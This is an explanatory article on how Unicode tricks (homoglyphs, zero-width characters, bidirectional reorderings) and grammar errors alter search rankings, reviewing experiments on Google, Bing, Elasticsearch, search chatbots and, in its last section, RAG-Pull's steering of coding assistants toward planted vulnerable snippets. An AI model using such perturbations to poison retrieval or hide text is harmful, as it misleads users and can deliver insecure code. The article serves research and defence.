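# Encoding and Grammatical Perturbations Against Text Ranking

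## How search systems read text, and how the same text can be encoded differently

A search engine answers a query by scoring the documents in its collection and listing the highest-scoring ones first. It computes these scores from the numbers that represent each document's characters in memory. A writer can change those numbers without changing how the page looks by replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet or inserting an invisible character. Small grammatical errors may be noticeable to a reader, but they leave the meaning intact and may still affect a ranking model's scores. A perturbation is a small, deliberate change of either kind that leaves a text readable but alters what a system computes from it.

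*Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), points out that users give most of their attention to the first few results, so content providers compete for those places. Stuffing a page with keywords is the old method of manipulating rankings. Rankings now also affect many AI assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a retriever fetches. Manipulating the ranking there changes the material the answer is based on.

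### From a query to a ranked list

Indexing comes first. A program goes through each document, splits its text into terms and records, for every term, which documents contain it and how often. BM25, the standard formula for ranking with such an index, adds up one contribution for each term t in the query q:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d, |d| is the length of the document, L is the average document length in the collection, and k₁ and b are constants set by an engineer. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is higher when fewer documents contain t, so a rare word counts for more than a common one. A term that is missing from the document contributes zero, even if the document contains a very similar word.

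A dense retriever works with embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With E(q) and E(d) as the embeddings of query and document, the score is their inner product:

s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

that is, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Many systems divide this by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. Liu and colleagues describe the usual architecture as a dual encoder: the network processes the query and the document separately, and nothing but the final comparison connects them. This lets the system compute all the document embeddings in advance. It also means that a change to a document takes effect when the system indexes it, before anyone has typed a query.

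Either method can cut millions of documents down to a short list. A reranker then scores the documents on that list with a slower model that processes the query and one candidate together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, set up one of their rerankers in the common way, by joining query and document into a single input for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and turning its output into a relevance score. A reranker can only reorder the short list, so it can't recover a document that the first stage left out, however well it would have scored that document.

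Most ranking experiments report either MRR@10 or nDCG@10. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or zero if the top ten contains none, averaged over all queries. If the first relevant document for a query moves from rank 1 to rank 4, that query's score falls from 1 to 0.25. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevance grades of the top ten results, each divided by log₂(rank + 1), and divides the total by the total for the best possible ordering. Because both measures are averaged over many queries, they reflect a general decline well but barely change when a single result is manipulated. Studies of targeted attacks therefore tend to count successes instead, though the definition of success varies between studies.

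### What a computer stores for a letter

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, assigns each character a number called a code point, usually written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. The lowercase Latin letter d, for example, is U+0064. An encoding then turns code points into bytes. UTF-8, by far the most common encoding on the web, uses one byte for basic Latin letters, two for Greek and Cyrillic letters, and up to four for other characters.

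Boucher (2024) describes how software displays text in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis. The software interprets the bytes as code points, looks up the characters, carries out the instructions of any control characters, and draws each remaining character in the shape the chosen font provides. Search software normally uses the code points directly, without carrying out those instructions or drawing the characters.

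The Unicode standard allows many strings to look the same on screen but be stored differently. Boucher counted 143,859 characters in the version current when he wrote, and version 18.0 brought the total to 172,808 in September 2026 (Unicode Consortium, 2026). Many characters that look alike are encoded separately for good reason. The Latin capital B and the Cyrillic capital В, for example, stand for different sounds and have different lowercase forms, so software that sorts text or changes its case needs to tell them apart.

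### Four classes of encoding perturbation

The scheme that later work uses comes from Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, who sorted these discrepancies into four classes.

Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), are valid characters designed to display nothing and take up no width. A font designer could choose to draw them, but common fonts leave them invisible. By contrast, when a font lacks a rare character, most programs show a small box in its place.

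Homoglyphs are characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different code points, such as Latin a and Cyrillic а. How similar they look also depends on the font. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that people are likely to confuse, and Boucher and colleagues took their substitutions from these lists.

Reorderings exploit Unicode's support for mixing left-to-right text, such as English, with right-to-left text, such as Arabic and Hebrew. Bidirectional controls are characters that override the normal direction of display, so a writer can store letters in one order and have the screen show them in another. This does not depend on the font. Boucher and colleagues give a procedure that produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ different stored versions of a string of n characters, all of which look the same.

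Deletions use control characters that Unicode inherited from teletypes. In software that obeys the backspace character, a letter followed by a backspace is not displayed, but it remains in the data. *Bad Characters* describes this class as largely independent of platform, but according to its companion website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, deletions display as intended only in some settings, such as when a Python program prints the string. Most systems also omit deleted text when a user copies a passage, so the attacker generally has to submit the bytes directly. For web search, this looks like the least practical of the four classes.

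The individual tricks were known before Boucher and colleagues published *Bad Characters*. Boucher's thesis traces look-alike fraud to July 2000, when someone registered a copy of PayPal's web address with a capital I in place of the final l. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which appeared two months before *Bad Characters*, tested zero-width characters on commercial text-analysis services. It listed 24 of these characters and described a 2018 phishing campaign that used them to hide malicious links from Microsoft's filters. *Bad Characters* added the common scheme and an automatic way to find damaging changes. Its evolutionary search tried different positions for the altered characters, kept the candidates that did the most harm, and required only the model's output.

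The team tested this attack on eight models, five open-source and three commercial, for tasks that included translation and detecting toxic comments. One injected change could reduce performance significantly, and three were enough to break most of the models for practical purposes. With five changes, attacks aimed at a particular answer succeeded up to 80.0% of the time on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The researchers targeted each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no change. These models classify or translate a single text, and the paper discusses search engines only in outline. Experiments on real search engines followed later.

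### One word, three systems

Boucher's thesis illustrates the problem for search with the word "dog". In UTF-8, the word is the three bytes 64 6F 67. A look-alike replaces the d with U+0501, a Cyrillic letter, and the o with U+03BF, the Greek omicron, and keeps the Latin g. It still has three characters but takes five bytes, D4 81 CE BF 67. How the look-alike is handled depends on the software that receives it.

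An exact-match index that does no cleaning treats the two strings as unrelated terms. A search for the ordinary word looks up only the entry for 64 6F 67, so a page that contains only the look-alike gets a BM25 score of zero for that word. A search for the look-alike finds only pages that contain the same look-alike. Very few pages will, so the term has a very high IDF, which raises those pages' scores for that search. Many real indexes clean text before storing it, a step called normalisation. Whether this restores the match depends on exactly what it converts.

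Neural models use a tokenizer to split text into the units they were trained on. BERT's tokenizer, whose code Google Research has published, works in two stages. The first stage removes any character that Unicode classifies as a control or format character, except tabs and line breaks, which it turns into spaces. For models without capital letters, it also converts the text to lower case and removes accents. The second stage splits each word into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, always taking the longest piece that fits. In the code's own example, "unaffable" becomes "un", "aff" and "able". If no piece fits at some point in a word, the tokenizer replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token.

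A common word like "dog" passes through as one unit. The first stage leaves a look-alike that starts with U+0501 unchanged, because Unicode treats its characters as ordinary letters and they carry no accents. In the second stage, the tokenizer looks for the longest known piece that starts with U+0501. If the vocabulary contains that letter, the word probably breaks into single letters, whose embeddings carry little information about dogs. If it doesn't, the entire word becomes "unknown", even though the g at its end is normal. All unknown words share one token, so a disguised "dog" and an equally disguised "cat" give the model the same input. An attacker may be able to hide a page this way, but it is a poor way to single one out.

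A zero-width space in the middle of "dog" cannot affect the score, because it is a format character and the first stage removes it before the text reaches the model. This very likely explains why invisible characters had no effect on three of the models in *Bad Characters*: a toxic-comment classifier from IBM, a model that recognises names and one that detects emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggested that either the training data had contained such characters or the tokenizer ignored them. The name recogniser was a version of BERT, and the emotion model was a version of DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT. All three invisible characters in the experiment belong to the category that Google's code discards.

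This cleaning only partly removes the other classes of perturbation. When the tokenizer drops a bidirectional control, the letters stay in their scrambled stored order. When it drops a backspace, the letter that the backspace was supposed to erase stays in the text. The results for IBM's classifier fit this pattern, since homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions cut its performance by up to 75% while invisible characters had no effect.

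Invisible characters are not all handled the same way. Variation selectors, which are invisible characters that choose between alternative forms of the character before them, are classified by Unicode as nonspacing marks, like accents. BERT's first cleaning step therefore does not remove them. Models that lowercase text remove them later, along with the accents. Models that keep capitals also keep the variation selectors, and a word that contains one may turn into "unknown". In version 18.0 of Unicode, the Unicode Consortium recommends that software make irregular uses of variation selectors visible, because researchers have used invisible sequences of them to attack AI applications. Hugging Face maintains its own version of BERT's cleaning step, and the source code on docs.rs also removes private-use and unassigned code points, which Google's version keeps. *Class BertTokenizer*, the manual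 page for Apache OpenNLP's version, mentions only the "removal of control characters", which is not specific enough to show which of these categories it removes.

A byte-level tokenizer needs no "unknown" token because it starts from the 256 possible values of a byte. It merges sequences that were frequent in its training text into larger units. The bytes of the plain "dog", 64 6F 67, have almost certainly merged into one unit. The disguised version, D4 81 CE BF 67, will become several units, perhaps with CE BF joined together, since omicron is a common letter in Greek. The disguised "dog" therefore remains distinct from both the plain "dog" and the disguised "cat". A zero-width space also remains, as three extra bytes, unless an earlier step removes it. Some tokenizers use a vocabulary of word pieces and fall back to bytes for any character that the vocabulary lacks. The tokenizer file that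 Ollama distributes with Google's Gemma 4 enables this fallback.

| Change to the text | Exact-match index, no cleaning | BERT-style tokenizer | Byte-level tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space inside a word | Keeps it: a new term | Drops it: no effect | Keeps it: extra bytes |
| Homoglyph | Keeps it: a new term | Splits the word into rare pieces, or marks it "unknown" | Keeps it: different bytes |
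| Reordering | Keeps the controls and the stored order | Drops the controls, keeps the stored order | Keeps both |
| Letter plus backspace | Keeps both | Drops the backspace, keeps the letter | Keeps both |

When a system keeps a character, that character can affect ranking, but the size of the effect has to be measured. A model trained on many disguised words might place them close to the plain ones. The effect also depends on which word the attacker picks. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checking, used an optimiser to choose the positions, and it often selected names and main verbs. The target was a BERT classifier, but the altered evidence also became harder for the retrieval step to find. Pipelines with mixed components need a separate check at each stage. If BM25 draws up the short list from an uncleaned index and a BERT model reranks it, an invisible character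 that has no effect on the reranker can still keep the document off the short list.

### Errors of grammar

A grammatical perturbation introduces a mistake in how words fit together, while every word is still spelled correctly and every code point is the expected one. In the sentence "The vaccine protects children against two diseases", an article error drops "the" or puts "a" where it does not belong. A preposition error gives "protects children of two diseases", a number error gives "two disease", and a verb-form error gives "the vaccine protect". Most readers will understand the sentence despite any of these errors, and many second-language writers make them unintentionally.

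Spelling errors change the letters inside a word and usually produce a string that is in no dictionary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, lists the usual operations for one well-known tool, DeepWordBug: swapping two neighbouring letters, or replacing, deleting or inserting one. Like a homoglyph, a misspelling can make a tokenizer split a known word into unfamiliar pieces, but a reader can see the misspelling. Replacing a word with a synonym ("shields" for "protects") changes the vocabulary but leaves spelling and grammar intact. Some research tools combine these kinds of change. TextBugger, also covered in the survey, has five operations, including replacing a character with a visually similar one and replacing a word with one of similar meaning, so its overall success rate is weak evidence of how well any one kind of change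 works.

The effect of a grammatical error also depends on the kind of retriever. Articles and prepositions occur in nearly every English document, so their IDF is close to zero and dropping one barely changes a BM25 score. Many indexes also reduce words to a stem, as Wu and colleagues did when preparing their data. Stemming turns "disease" and "diseases" into the same term, which removes the number error, much as BERT's tokenizer removes the zero-width space. A dense retriever normally receives the sentence with its errors, and any effect they have on its ranking is learned from its training data.

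### Query, document or training data

An attacker can alter the query, the document or, if the retriever is learned, its training data. *Bad Characters* separates attacks on searching, which alter the query, from attacks on indexing, which alter the document. Wu and colleagues distinguish similarly between query attacks and document manipulation in their tests of ranking models.

Publishers can easily alter their own documents, which in an exact-match index usually makes them rank lower for ordinary queries or disappear from the results. Some publishers may want this. Boucher and colleagues imagine a company that disguises the bad news in its financial filings so that analysts who search for it find nothing, although anyone can still read the text. Promoting a document by this method alone is much harder under BM25, because a disguised word can only lose matches with an ordinary query. With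 a dense retriever, promotion may also be possible, because a change in the text can move the embedding towards a query as well as away from it.

Altering only the query mostly harms the person searching, who gets fewer or worse results. The attacker also has to get the altered query into the search box. Boucher's thesis describes how that could work when the attacker also controls a document. A campaigner for an unproven drug builds websites that disguise the drug's name in a particular way, then uses the same disguised name in social media posts. Anyone who copies the name from a post into a search engine sees the campaigner's sites at the top, while anyone who types it by hand gets the normal results. Boucher calls these two effects surfacing and hiding. The sites are promoted only for the altered query, and saying just that they "rank first" would leave that out.

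The third place an attacker can alter text is the training data. A neural retriever learns from examples of queries paired with relevant documents. An attacker who can add altered examples may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. *BadNL* (2020) did this with text classifiers. Its character-level triggers changed a word by at most three characters, and it also listed zero-width characters as a way to make hidden triggers. The trigger must survive the tokenizer during training, so that the model can learn it, and again in use. Grammatical errors easily meet this condition because they are made of ordinary words. Surveys of robustness can leave out poisoned training data. The one by Liu and colleagues, for example, covers only attacks on a finished model.

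## Altered encodings on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch

Outsiders cannot inspect how Google and Bing clean the text they index, so they cannot tell from Unicode's character tables alone whether an altered word will still match. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Boosting Big Brother* by building a website of altered pages and asking both engines to index it. They also ran the same kinds of page through Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that organisations install for their own documents, and sent altered prompts to the chatbots that Microsoft and Google had recently added to their search products.

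### A name to copy and paste

These tests are based on the attack outlined earlier, in which a campaigner promoting an unproven drug uses the same altered name on their own websites and in social media posts. The campaigner first submits the sites to the major search engines and posts about the drug only once the engines have indexed them.

The drug's name is long, so a reader who wants to look it up copies it from the post and pastes it into a search box. The engine finds the altered name only on the campaigner's sites, so it looks to the reader as if most of the internet supports the claim.

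The attack takes few resources. Boucher and colleagues assume that the campaigner can't change the search engine, doesn't know which engine the reader will use, and has no other way to rank the sites above similar ones. They count the attack as a success if the sites reach the first page of results.

If the reader types the name instead, the attack fails, because a keyboard enters the ordinary code points. Boucher and colleagues accept that some readers will retype the name or go straight to a source they trust. The campaigner needs only those who copy and paste, or who use a function that searches for selected text with a click. The dependence on copying also helps conceal the campaign. Regulators who don't know about the altered spelling are unlikely to find the pages, as the team noted in *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a post on their laboratory's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper.

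### Disruption, hiding and surfacing

The experiments use three measures. In the formulas below, S(x) is the set of web addresses on an engine's first results page for an ordinary query x, x′ is x with a perturbation, and u′ is the address of a page with altered text.

Disruption is the share of the ordinary results that disappear when someone searches with the altered query:

M_d = 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|

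If the ordinary query returns ten pages and the altered query returns seven of them, disruption is 0.3. The measure doesn't account for the order of the results or show whether the replacements are worse.

Hiding pairs an altered page with an ordinary query:

M_h = 0 if u′ ∈ S(x), and 1 otherwise

Surfacing pairs an altered page with a query altered in the same way:

M_s = 1 if u′ ∈ S(x′), and 0 otherwise

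Averaged over many pages, M_h gives the share of altered pages that an ordinary search misses, and M_s gives the share that a matching altered search finds. A page in tenth place counts as much as a page in first place.

### A wiki in eight versions

Boucher and colleagues used Simple Wikipedia as test material, an English edition for children and learners that had 224,219 articles at the time. They made eight versions of the text, including an unaltered control. Three versions had an invisible character between every two neighbouring characters: the zero-width space, the zero-width non-joiner or the zero-width joiner. The non-joiner and joiner have a legitimate use in scripts such as Arabic, where they control whether neighbouring letters connect. Another version replaced every character with a randomly chosen homoglyph. The reordered version stored the text backwards, with a bidirectional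 control that made it display normally. The last two versions contained extra letters, each followed by a backspace or delete character. These characters left visible traces in most browsers, so an attacker would probably avoid them.

Elasticsearch runs on a local machine, so the team could index the whole encyclopaedia in every version. For Google and Bing, they had to publish a website and wait for the engines to index it. The site, which they called the Bad Search Wiki, held all eight versions of 100 randomly chosen articles, each with only its title and plain text. They used page addresses that gave the engines no information beyond what was on the page.

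For the hiding test, they searched one version at a time, using each article's ordinary title. For the surfacing test, they searched the whole wiki with the altered title. The percentages below come from charts in Boucher's thesis, which reprints the experiments.

| Version of the page | Google: hidden | Google: surfaced | Bing: hidden | Bing: surfaced | Elasticsearch: hidden | Elasticsearch: surfaced |
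|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered control | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 45% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 45% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 34% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 99% |
| Reordering | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Letter plus backspace | 100% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 99% |
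| Letter plus delete | 96% | 18% | 71% | 57% | 100% | 99% |

### Google

Google found nearly all the pages with joiners or non-joiners when the team searched for the ordinary title, so it evidently removes or ignores these two characters. For pages with homoglyphs or reorderings, a search for the ordinary title returned none of the indexed pages, while a search for the matching altered title returned almost all of them. Of the perturbations tested, only homoglyphs and reorderings would work for the drug campaign on Google.

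The control's surfacing score is surprisingly low: an ordinary title found its ordinary page only 39% of the time. Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google treated the control, joiner and non-joiner pages as duplicates and showed one at random. The three scores roughly fit this explanation, since they add up to 118% and would add up to 100% if Google always showed exactly one of the pages. A low surfacing score can therefore mean that Google recognised the altered page as a copy and showed another copy instead.

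The zero-width space fits neither pattern. It hid every indexed page, so Google doesn't simply remove it, but the matching query found the page less than half the time. The paper doesn't explain why.

### Bing

Bing treated nearly every version as a different text. All three invisible characters and the homoglyphs hid every indexed page from a search for the ordinary title, and every perturbation except the backspace surfaced more than half of its pages. Reordering surfaced the most, at 100%, although about a fifth of the reordered pages still appeared in searches for their ordinary titles. Boucher and colleagues concluded that Bing had little or no protection against any of these changes.

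The Bing figures are less certain than Google's because Bing indexed fewer pages. The team set up a second copy of the site and pooled the results, but the charts still show only about 70 indexed pages for the best-covered version. With 60 pages, a score like the 71% for homoglyphs would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Differences between Bing's mid-range scores may therefore be due to chance.

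Google also never indexed some of the wiki's pages, although the team spent a year trying to get them all indexed, using site maps, crawl requests and a friendlier domain name. The hiding charts show unindexed pages separately from hidden ones, but the surfacing charts only divide pages into present and absent. The team doesn't explain how it counted unindexed pages in the surfacing charts. If it counted them as absent, some of the low surfacing scores partly reflect poor indexing.

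### Elasticsearch

Elasticsearch's results are the easiest to interpret because it indexed every page. No perturbed page appeared in a search for the ordinary title, and for all but one perturbation, the matching query returned 99% of pages. Homoglyphs picked by hand to look as natural as possible gave the same result, so an attacker on Elasticsearch can avoid the odd-looking text that random substitution can produce.

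The zero-width space was the exception, hiding every page and surfacing none. Boucher and colleagues inferred that Elasticsearch ignores the character in queries, but one of their results counts against this. When they put zero-width spaces only in the article titles, searches for the ordinary titles missed all of these pages, while searches for the altered titles found 99% of them. If Elasticsearch ignored the character in queries, both searches would have returned the same results.

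Word boundaries may be a better explanation. Under the Unicode Consortium's default rules, a zero-width space separates words, while a joiner or non-joiner does not. Elasticsearch's standard tokenizer follows these rules, according to *Standard tokenizer*, a manual page from Elastic, the company that develops the engine. Text with a zero-width space after every letter would become one-letter words. An ordinary title would match none of them, and an altered title would match nearly every page altered the same way, because nearly every page contains the same letters. This explanation also has a gap, because a backspace separates words under the same rules, yet the backspace pages surfaced 99% of the time. Without a list of the tokens Elasticsearch produced in the experiment, the cause remains uncertain.

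In *Char_Filter pattern replace is not behaving correctly*, a thread on Elastic's support forum, a user describes a database in which some texts had a non-joiner after each letter. Output in the thread shows that the standard tokenizer kept the non-joiners inside the words, so a search for "test" missed a text that appeared to contain that word. The user was trying to repair the database, and nothing in the thread suggests an attack.

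### Changes and absolute scores

The summary table in *Boosting Big Brother* gives changes relative to unaltered text, and a caption describes larger numbers as more successful attacks. For surfacing, these numbers are easy to misread because they depend on how often the control pages surfaced. On Elasticsearch, the value for homoglyphs is just 1%, because 99% of the homoglyph pages surfaced, compared with 98% of the control pages. On Google, the value is 58%, even though a slightly smaller share of the homoglyph pages surfaced (97%), because only 39% of the control pages did.

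Even the sign of the change from the control can mislead. The zero-width space has a value of plus 6% on Google, where it surfaced 45% of pages, but an attacker would prefer the result for homoglyphs on Bing, which surfaced 71% despite a value of minus 27%. Subtracting the control makes more sense for hiding, where all three controls were close to zero, so the change is nearly the same as the absolute score.

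### Altered questions on the open web

All these searches covered only the team's own pages. To test searches of the open web, Boucher and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions. They inserted one, three, five, seven or nine perturbations at random positions and compared the results with those for the original question. They altered only the queries, so the experiment measures disruption but not the effect of planted pages.

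Reorderings caused the most disruption. On Google, three of them left only about a tenth of the original results, and nine caused 99% disruption. Nine homoglyphs caused 77%, nine zero-width spaces 68%, and nine deletions 66%. The joiner caused only 2%. The paper describes Google as resistant to the non-joiner too, but nine non-joiners still replaced 21% of the results. On Bing, nine perturbations of any kind caused at least 61% disruption, and every kind except the non-joiner caused at least 86%.

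Small numbers of the other perturbations did less harm. According to the team, a single altered character may land in a word that matters little to the question, while nine are likely to damage something important. An attacker who alters a drug name doesn't depend on luck, because the name is the whole query.

Boucher and colleagues also examined the pages that appeared only for the altered questions. They collected 26,404 addresses from 6,567 websites. The most frequent were well-known sites, led by Wikipedia and ResearchGate. They did not check whether any of the results belonged to a malicious campaign.

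On Bing, the same few pages kept appearing for unrelated questions that contained reorderings. One page, with spaces between the letters of its text and hyphens between the letters of its address, appeared 121 times across 74 questions. A broken PDF on a NASA website appeared for 59 questions. Bing may have split the reordered words into fragments and matched them to pages that happened to contain similar fragments. These pages complicate the drug campaign, which relies on the altered name appearing nowhere else. On Bing, at least, accidental matches could compete for the same places in the results.

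### Search chatbots

In 2023 Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google's Bard both cited web pages in their answers. Boucher and colleagues gave both chatbots every version of each wiki article's title, starting a new conversation each time. They then used the disruption formula to compare the addresses cited for each altered title with those cited for the unaltered one.

Reordered titles changed all the citations in both chatbots. Homoglyphs changed 93% of Bing's citations and 100% of Bard's, while the other perturbations changed 18% to 35% of Bing's and 23% to 40% of Bard's. The team also compared the wording of the answers with chrF, a score based on how many short sequences of characters two texts share. Reorderings and homoglyphs again had the greatest effect, lowering the score by 92% and 85% for Bing and by 94% and 88% for Bard.

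The smaller effects may not come from the altered characters. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so some citations would change even if nobody altered the title. A proper control would put each unaltered title to the chatbot twice and measure the difference between the two answers. The team probably compared each unaltered answer with itself instead, because the published 100% rise in disruption is possible only if the control had a disruption of about zero, and the 94% drop in chrF is possible only if the control's answers matched almost perfectly. Ordinary variation could therefore account for some or all of the 18% to 40%. It is a much less plausible explanation for the results with reorderings and homoglyphs, where nearly every citation changed.

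Boucher and colleagues concluded that both chatbots were highly vulnerable to manipulation through reorderings and homoglyphs. In their experiment, altered prompts led the chatbots to different sources. The team didn't measure how often the chatbots cited a planted page, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker can choose those sources.

The paper also tests two kinds of tool that work alongside search: a plagiarism checker and summarising models. The team altered 50 quotations as heavily as possible and submitted them to the plagiarism checker in Grammarly, a writing assistant. It flagged none of them, whichever perturbation the team used. They left out deletions because the browser carries these out before Grammarly receives the text. A plagiarism checker has to find a matching source, much as a search engine does, so this result resembles hiding. But the paper doesn't report how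 many of the unaltered quotations Grammarly flagged. The team also altered 500 news articles and gave them to three summarising models. The summaries shared little wording with those of the original articles, and some left out the main point of the story.

### What an attacker gains

Hiding a page is easy because the attacker needs to control only the page, and on each engine at least four perturbations hid every indexed copy. However, the team altered every character of every article, which left no ordinary words for a search to match. In the drug scenario, the campaigner alters only the drug's name. Regulators who search for that name would probably miss the page, but the rest of the text is normal, so they could still find it by searching for the illness or for another phrase from the page.

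Surfacing a page also requires the searcher to submit the same altered string. With homoglyphs, two people who disguise the same name independently will probably produce different strings, because the name may contain several letters that have look-alikes, and many of these letters have more than one. The campaigner therefore has to supply the exact version and get people to copy it. Deletions are a poor choice for this even on Elasticsearch, where they surfaced 99% of pages, because most systems leave out deleted text when someone copies a passage.

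Neither measure shows that an altered page can rise in the results for an ordinary query. The hiding test comes closest to checking this, and its results suggest the opposite. On Google and Bing, the query was the altered page's own title, and the page competed with at most about a hundred others, all altered in the same way. Most perturbations still kept it out of the top ten. For an ordinary query, these changes demote a page or leave it where it was.

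The full drug scenario is also untested. Boucher and colleagues showed that Google and Bing index altered pages and that matching queries can find them within a small site. They didn't put an altered name on pages competing with the rest of the web and then search for it in an ordinary search box. The blog post describes changing a single character of the name, but the wiki experiments changed every character. On an engine that matches exact strings, changing one character should be enough. On Google and Bing, spelling correction might repair one odd letter more easily than a whole word of them, but the published experiments don't settle whether it does.

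### Since 2023

Boucher and colleagues told the operators of Google and Bing about the attack before they published. They recommended showing a warning when a query contains suspicious characters, or adding a cleaning step to the search system. The 2024 thesis repeats the original results without a new test, but it also reports how companies responded to an earlier warning about the attacks on language models in *Bad Characters*. More than two years after that warning, the companies had made "virtually no changes", except that Google Translate appeared to have become robust to homoglyphs and invisible characters. It was still vulnerable to bidirectional controls. Because these findings concern a related problem, they don't show whether the companies have fixed their search engines.

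Wikimedia has also changed the search software for its wikis. *Harmonize Invisibles in Cirrus Language Analysis* (2025), an entry in its public task tracker, reports that tokenizers for different languages treated invisible characters inconsistently. For example, a Chinese tokenizer split words at joiners and non-joiners, while a Japanese one failed to split text at a zero-width space. Developers have since merged a patch to make the treatment more uniform. They described the inconsistencies as minor issues in language processing and did not mention attacks, which suggests that ordinary maintenance can close some of these gaps.

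For Google and Bing, there appears to be no published retest from 2024 to 2026, no public reply to the findings and no documented case of misuse, so how the two engines treat these characters today is unknown. Bing's chatbot is now Copilot, and Bard is now Gemini. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026), a news report, describes how researchers used a custom font to show people text that differed from what AI assistants received. The trick worked on Copilot, Gemini and several others, but the demonstration did not test how they handle homoglyphs, invisible characters or bidirectional controls.

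## Invisible characters and emoticons in retrieval for AI assistants

The experiments on Bing's chatbot and Bard left open whether an attacker can choose an assistant's sources. In two studies from late 2025, researchers came closer to an answer by planting documents in their own retrieval systems and measuring how often a dense retriever picked them. One study hid invisible characters in requests for computer code and in the code itself. The other used emoticons, which are faces typed with punctuation marks that readers can see but rarely think about.

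### Invisible characters in a code search

In *RAG-Pull*, Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) studied coding assistants that look up examples before writing a program. The user describes a task in plain language, a dense retriever finds code snippets, and a language model bases its answer on them. The attacker wants the assistant to reproduce a snippet with a security flaw.

The study covers three situations. In the first, the attacker runs a website that improves people's prompts and hides invisible characters in the text it returns. In the second, the attacker publishes a flawed snippet in a public code repository and hides the characters there. In the third, the attacker does both. The attacker can score any number of trial texts with the retriever's embedding model but doesn't need to know how the model works.

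An attacker who can alter only one side has to search for insertions that work. Stambolic and colleagues used differential evolution, the search method also used in *Bad Characters*. Each candidate is a list of insertions, each specifying one of 382 invisible characters and its position in the text. The program mixes and mutates the candidates, and replaces an old one only if the new one scores better.

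When the attacker alters the planted document t, the search looks for the version t′ that minimises

L_document = −s(E(q), E(t′))

where s is the cosine similarity and q is the user's unaltered query. This simply makes the document as similar to the query as possible. When the attacker alters the query instead, the formula has a second term:

L_query = −s(E(q′), E(t)) + s(E(q′), E(r))

Here r is the ordinary snippet closest to the query. The search therefore favours altered queries q′ that are closer to the planted snippet and farther from r. An attacker who doesn't know what the collection contains can write a plausible r.

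An attacker who controls both the query and the planted snippet doesn't need to search for effective perturbations. Stambolic and colleagues put the same invisible character throughout both, except where it would have stopped the code from running, and this was enough to make the two embeddings similar.

They tested one retriever, a code-embedding model from Salesforce, on three small collections: 239 Java snippets, 256 Python snippets from Python Alpaca, and 424 Python snippets from CyberNative. In the Java and Python Alpaca collections, they planted a short, generic snippet that would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine. In CyberNative, they planted four snippets with different flaws, one at a time. The table shows how often the planted snippet reached the top five results.

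| Collection and planted flaw | Query altered | Document altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 99.58% | 0% | 100% |
| Python Alpaca | 23.44% | 17.19% | 100% |
| CyberNative: runs user input as commands | 44.08% | 16.51% | 100% |
| CyberNative: insecure password check | 4.96% | 1.90% | 100% |
| CyberNative: insecure database query | 2.13% | 3.03% | 100% |
| CyberNative: unsafe loading of stored data | 1.90% | 3.06% | 100% |

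When both the query and the document were altered, the planted snippet always reached the top five, and it ranked first for at least 74.76% of queries in every row. Altering only one of them gave much less consistent results. Stambolic and colleagues describe query changes as consistently more effective than document changes, but in the last two rows document changes worked slightly better. Both figures in those rows are so low that the difference amounts to a handful of queries.

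The invisible characters also contributed little to some of the successes. The first CyberNative snippet already ranked high for many queries because many tasks in that collection call for similar code, which the researchers say largely explains the successes in several of the CyberNative tests. They also tried three limits on the number of insertions for CyberNative and reported the best rank from any of them, which makes the results look better. The other three snippets rarely suited the task. For instance, a flawed database query has little in common with a request that doesn't involve a database, and adding a few invisible characters rarely overcame such a mismatch.

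Stambolic and colleagues could not explain why Java was so much easier to attack through the query. They suggest three possible reasons, none of which they tested: the Java queries were shorter and more uniform, the embedding model may have seen more Java in training, or the rigid structure of Java code makes its embeddings easier to manipulate.

### Why altering the query has more effect

Changing the query affects every document's score, while changing one document affects only its own. This table uses invented cosines to show the difference.

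| | Nothing altered | Planted snippet altered | Query altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Related snippet | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Another related snippet | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Planted snippet | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Rank of planted snippet | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

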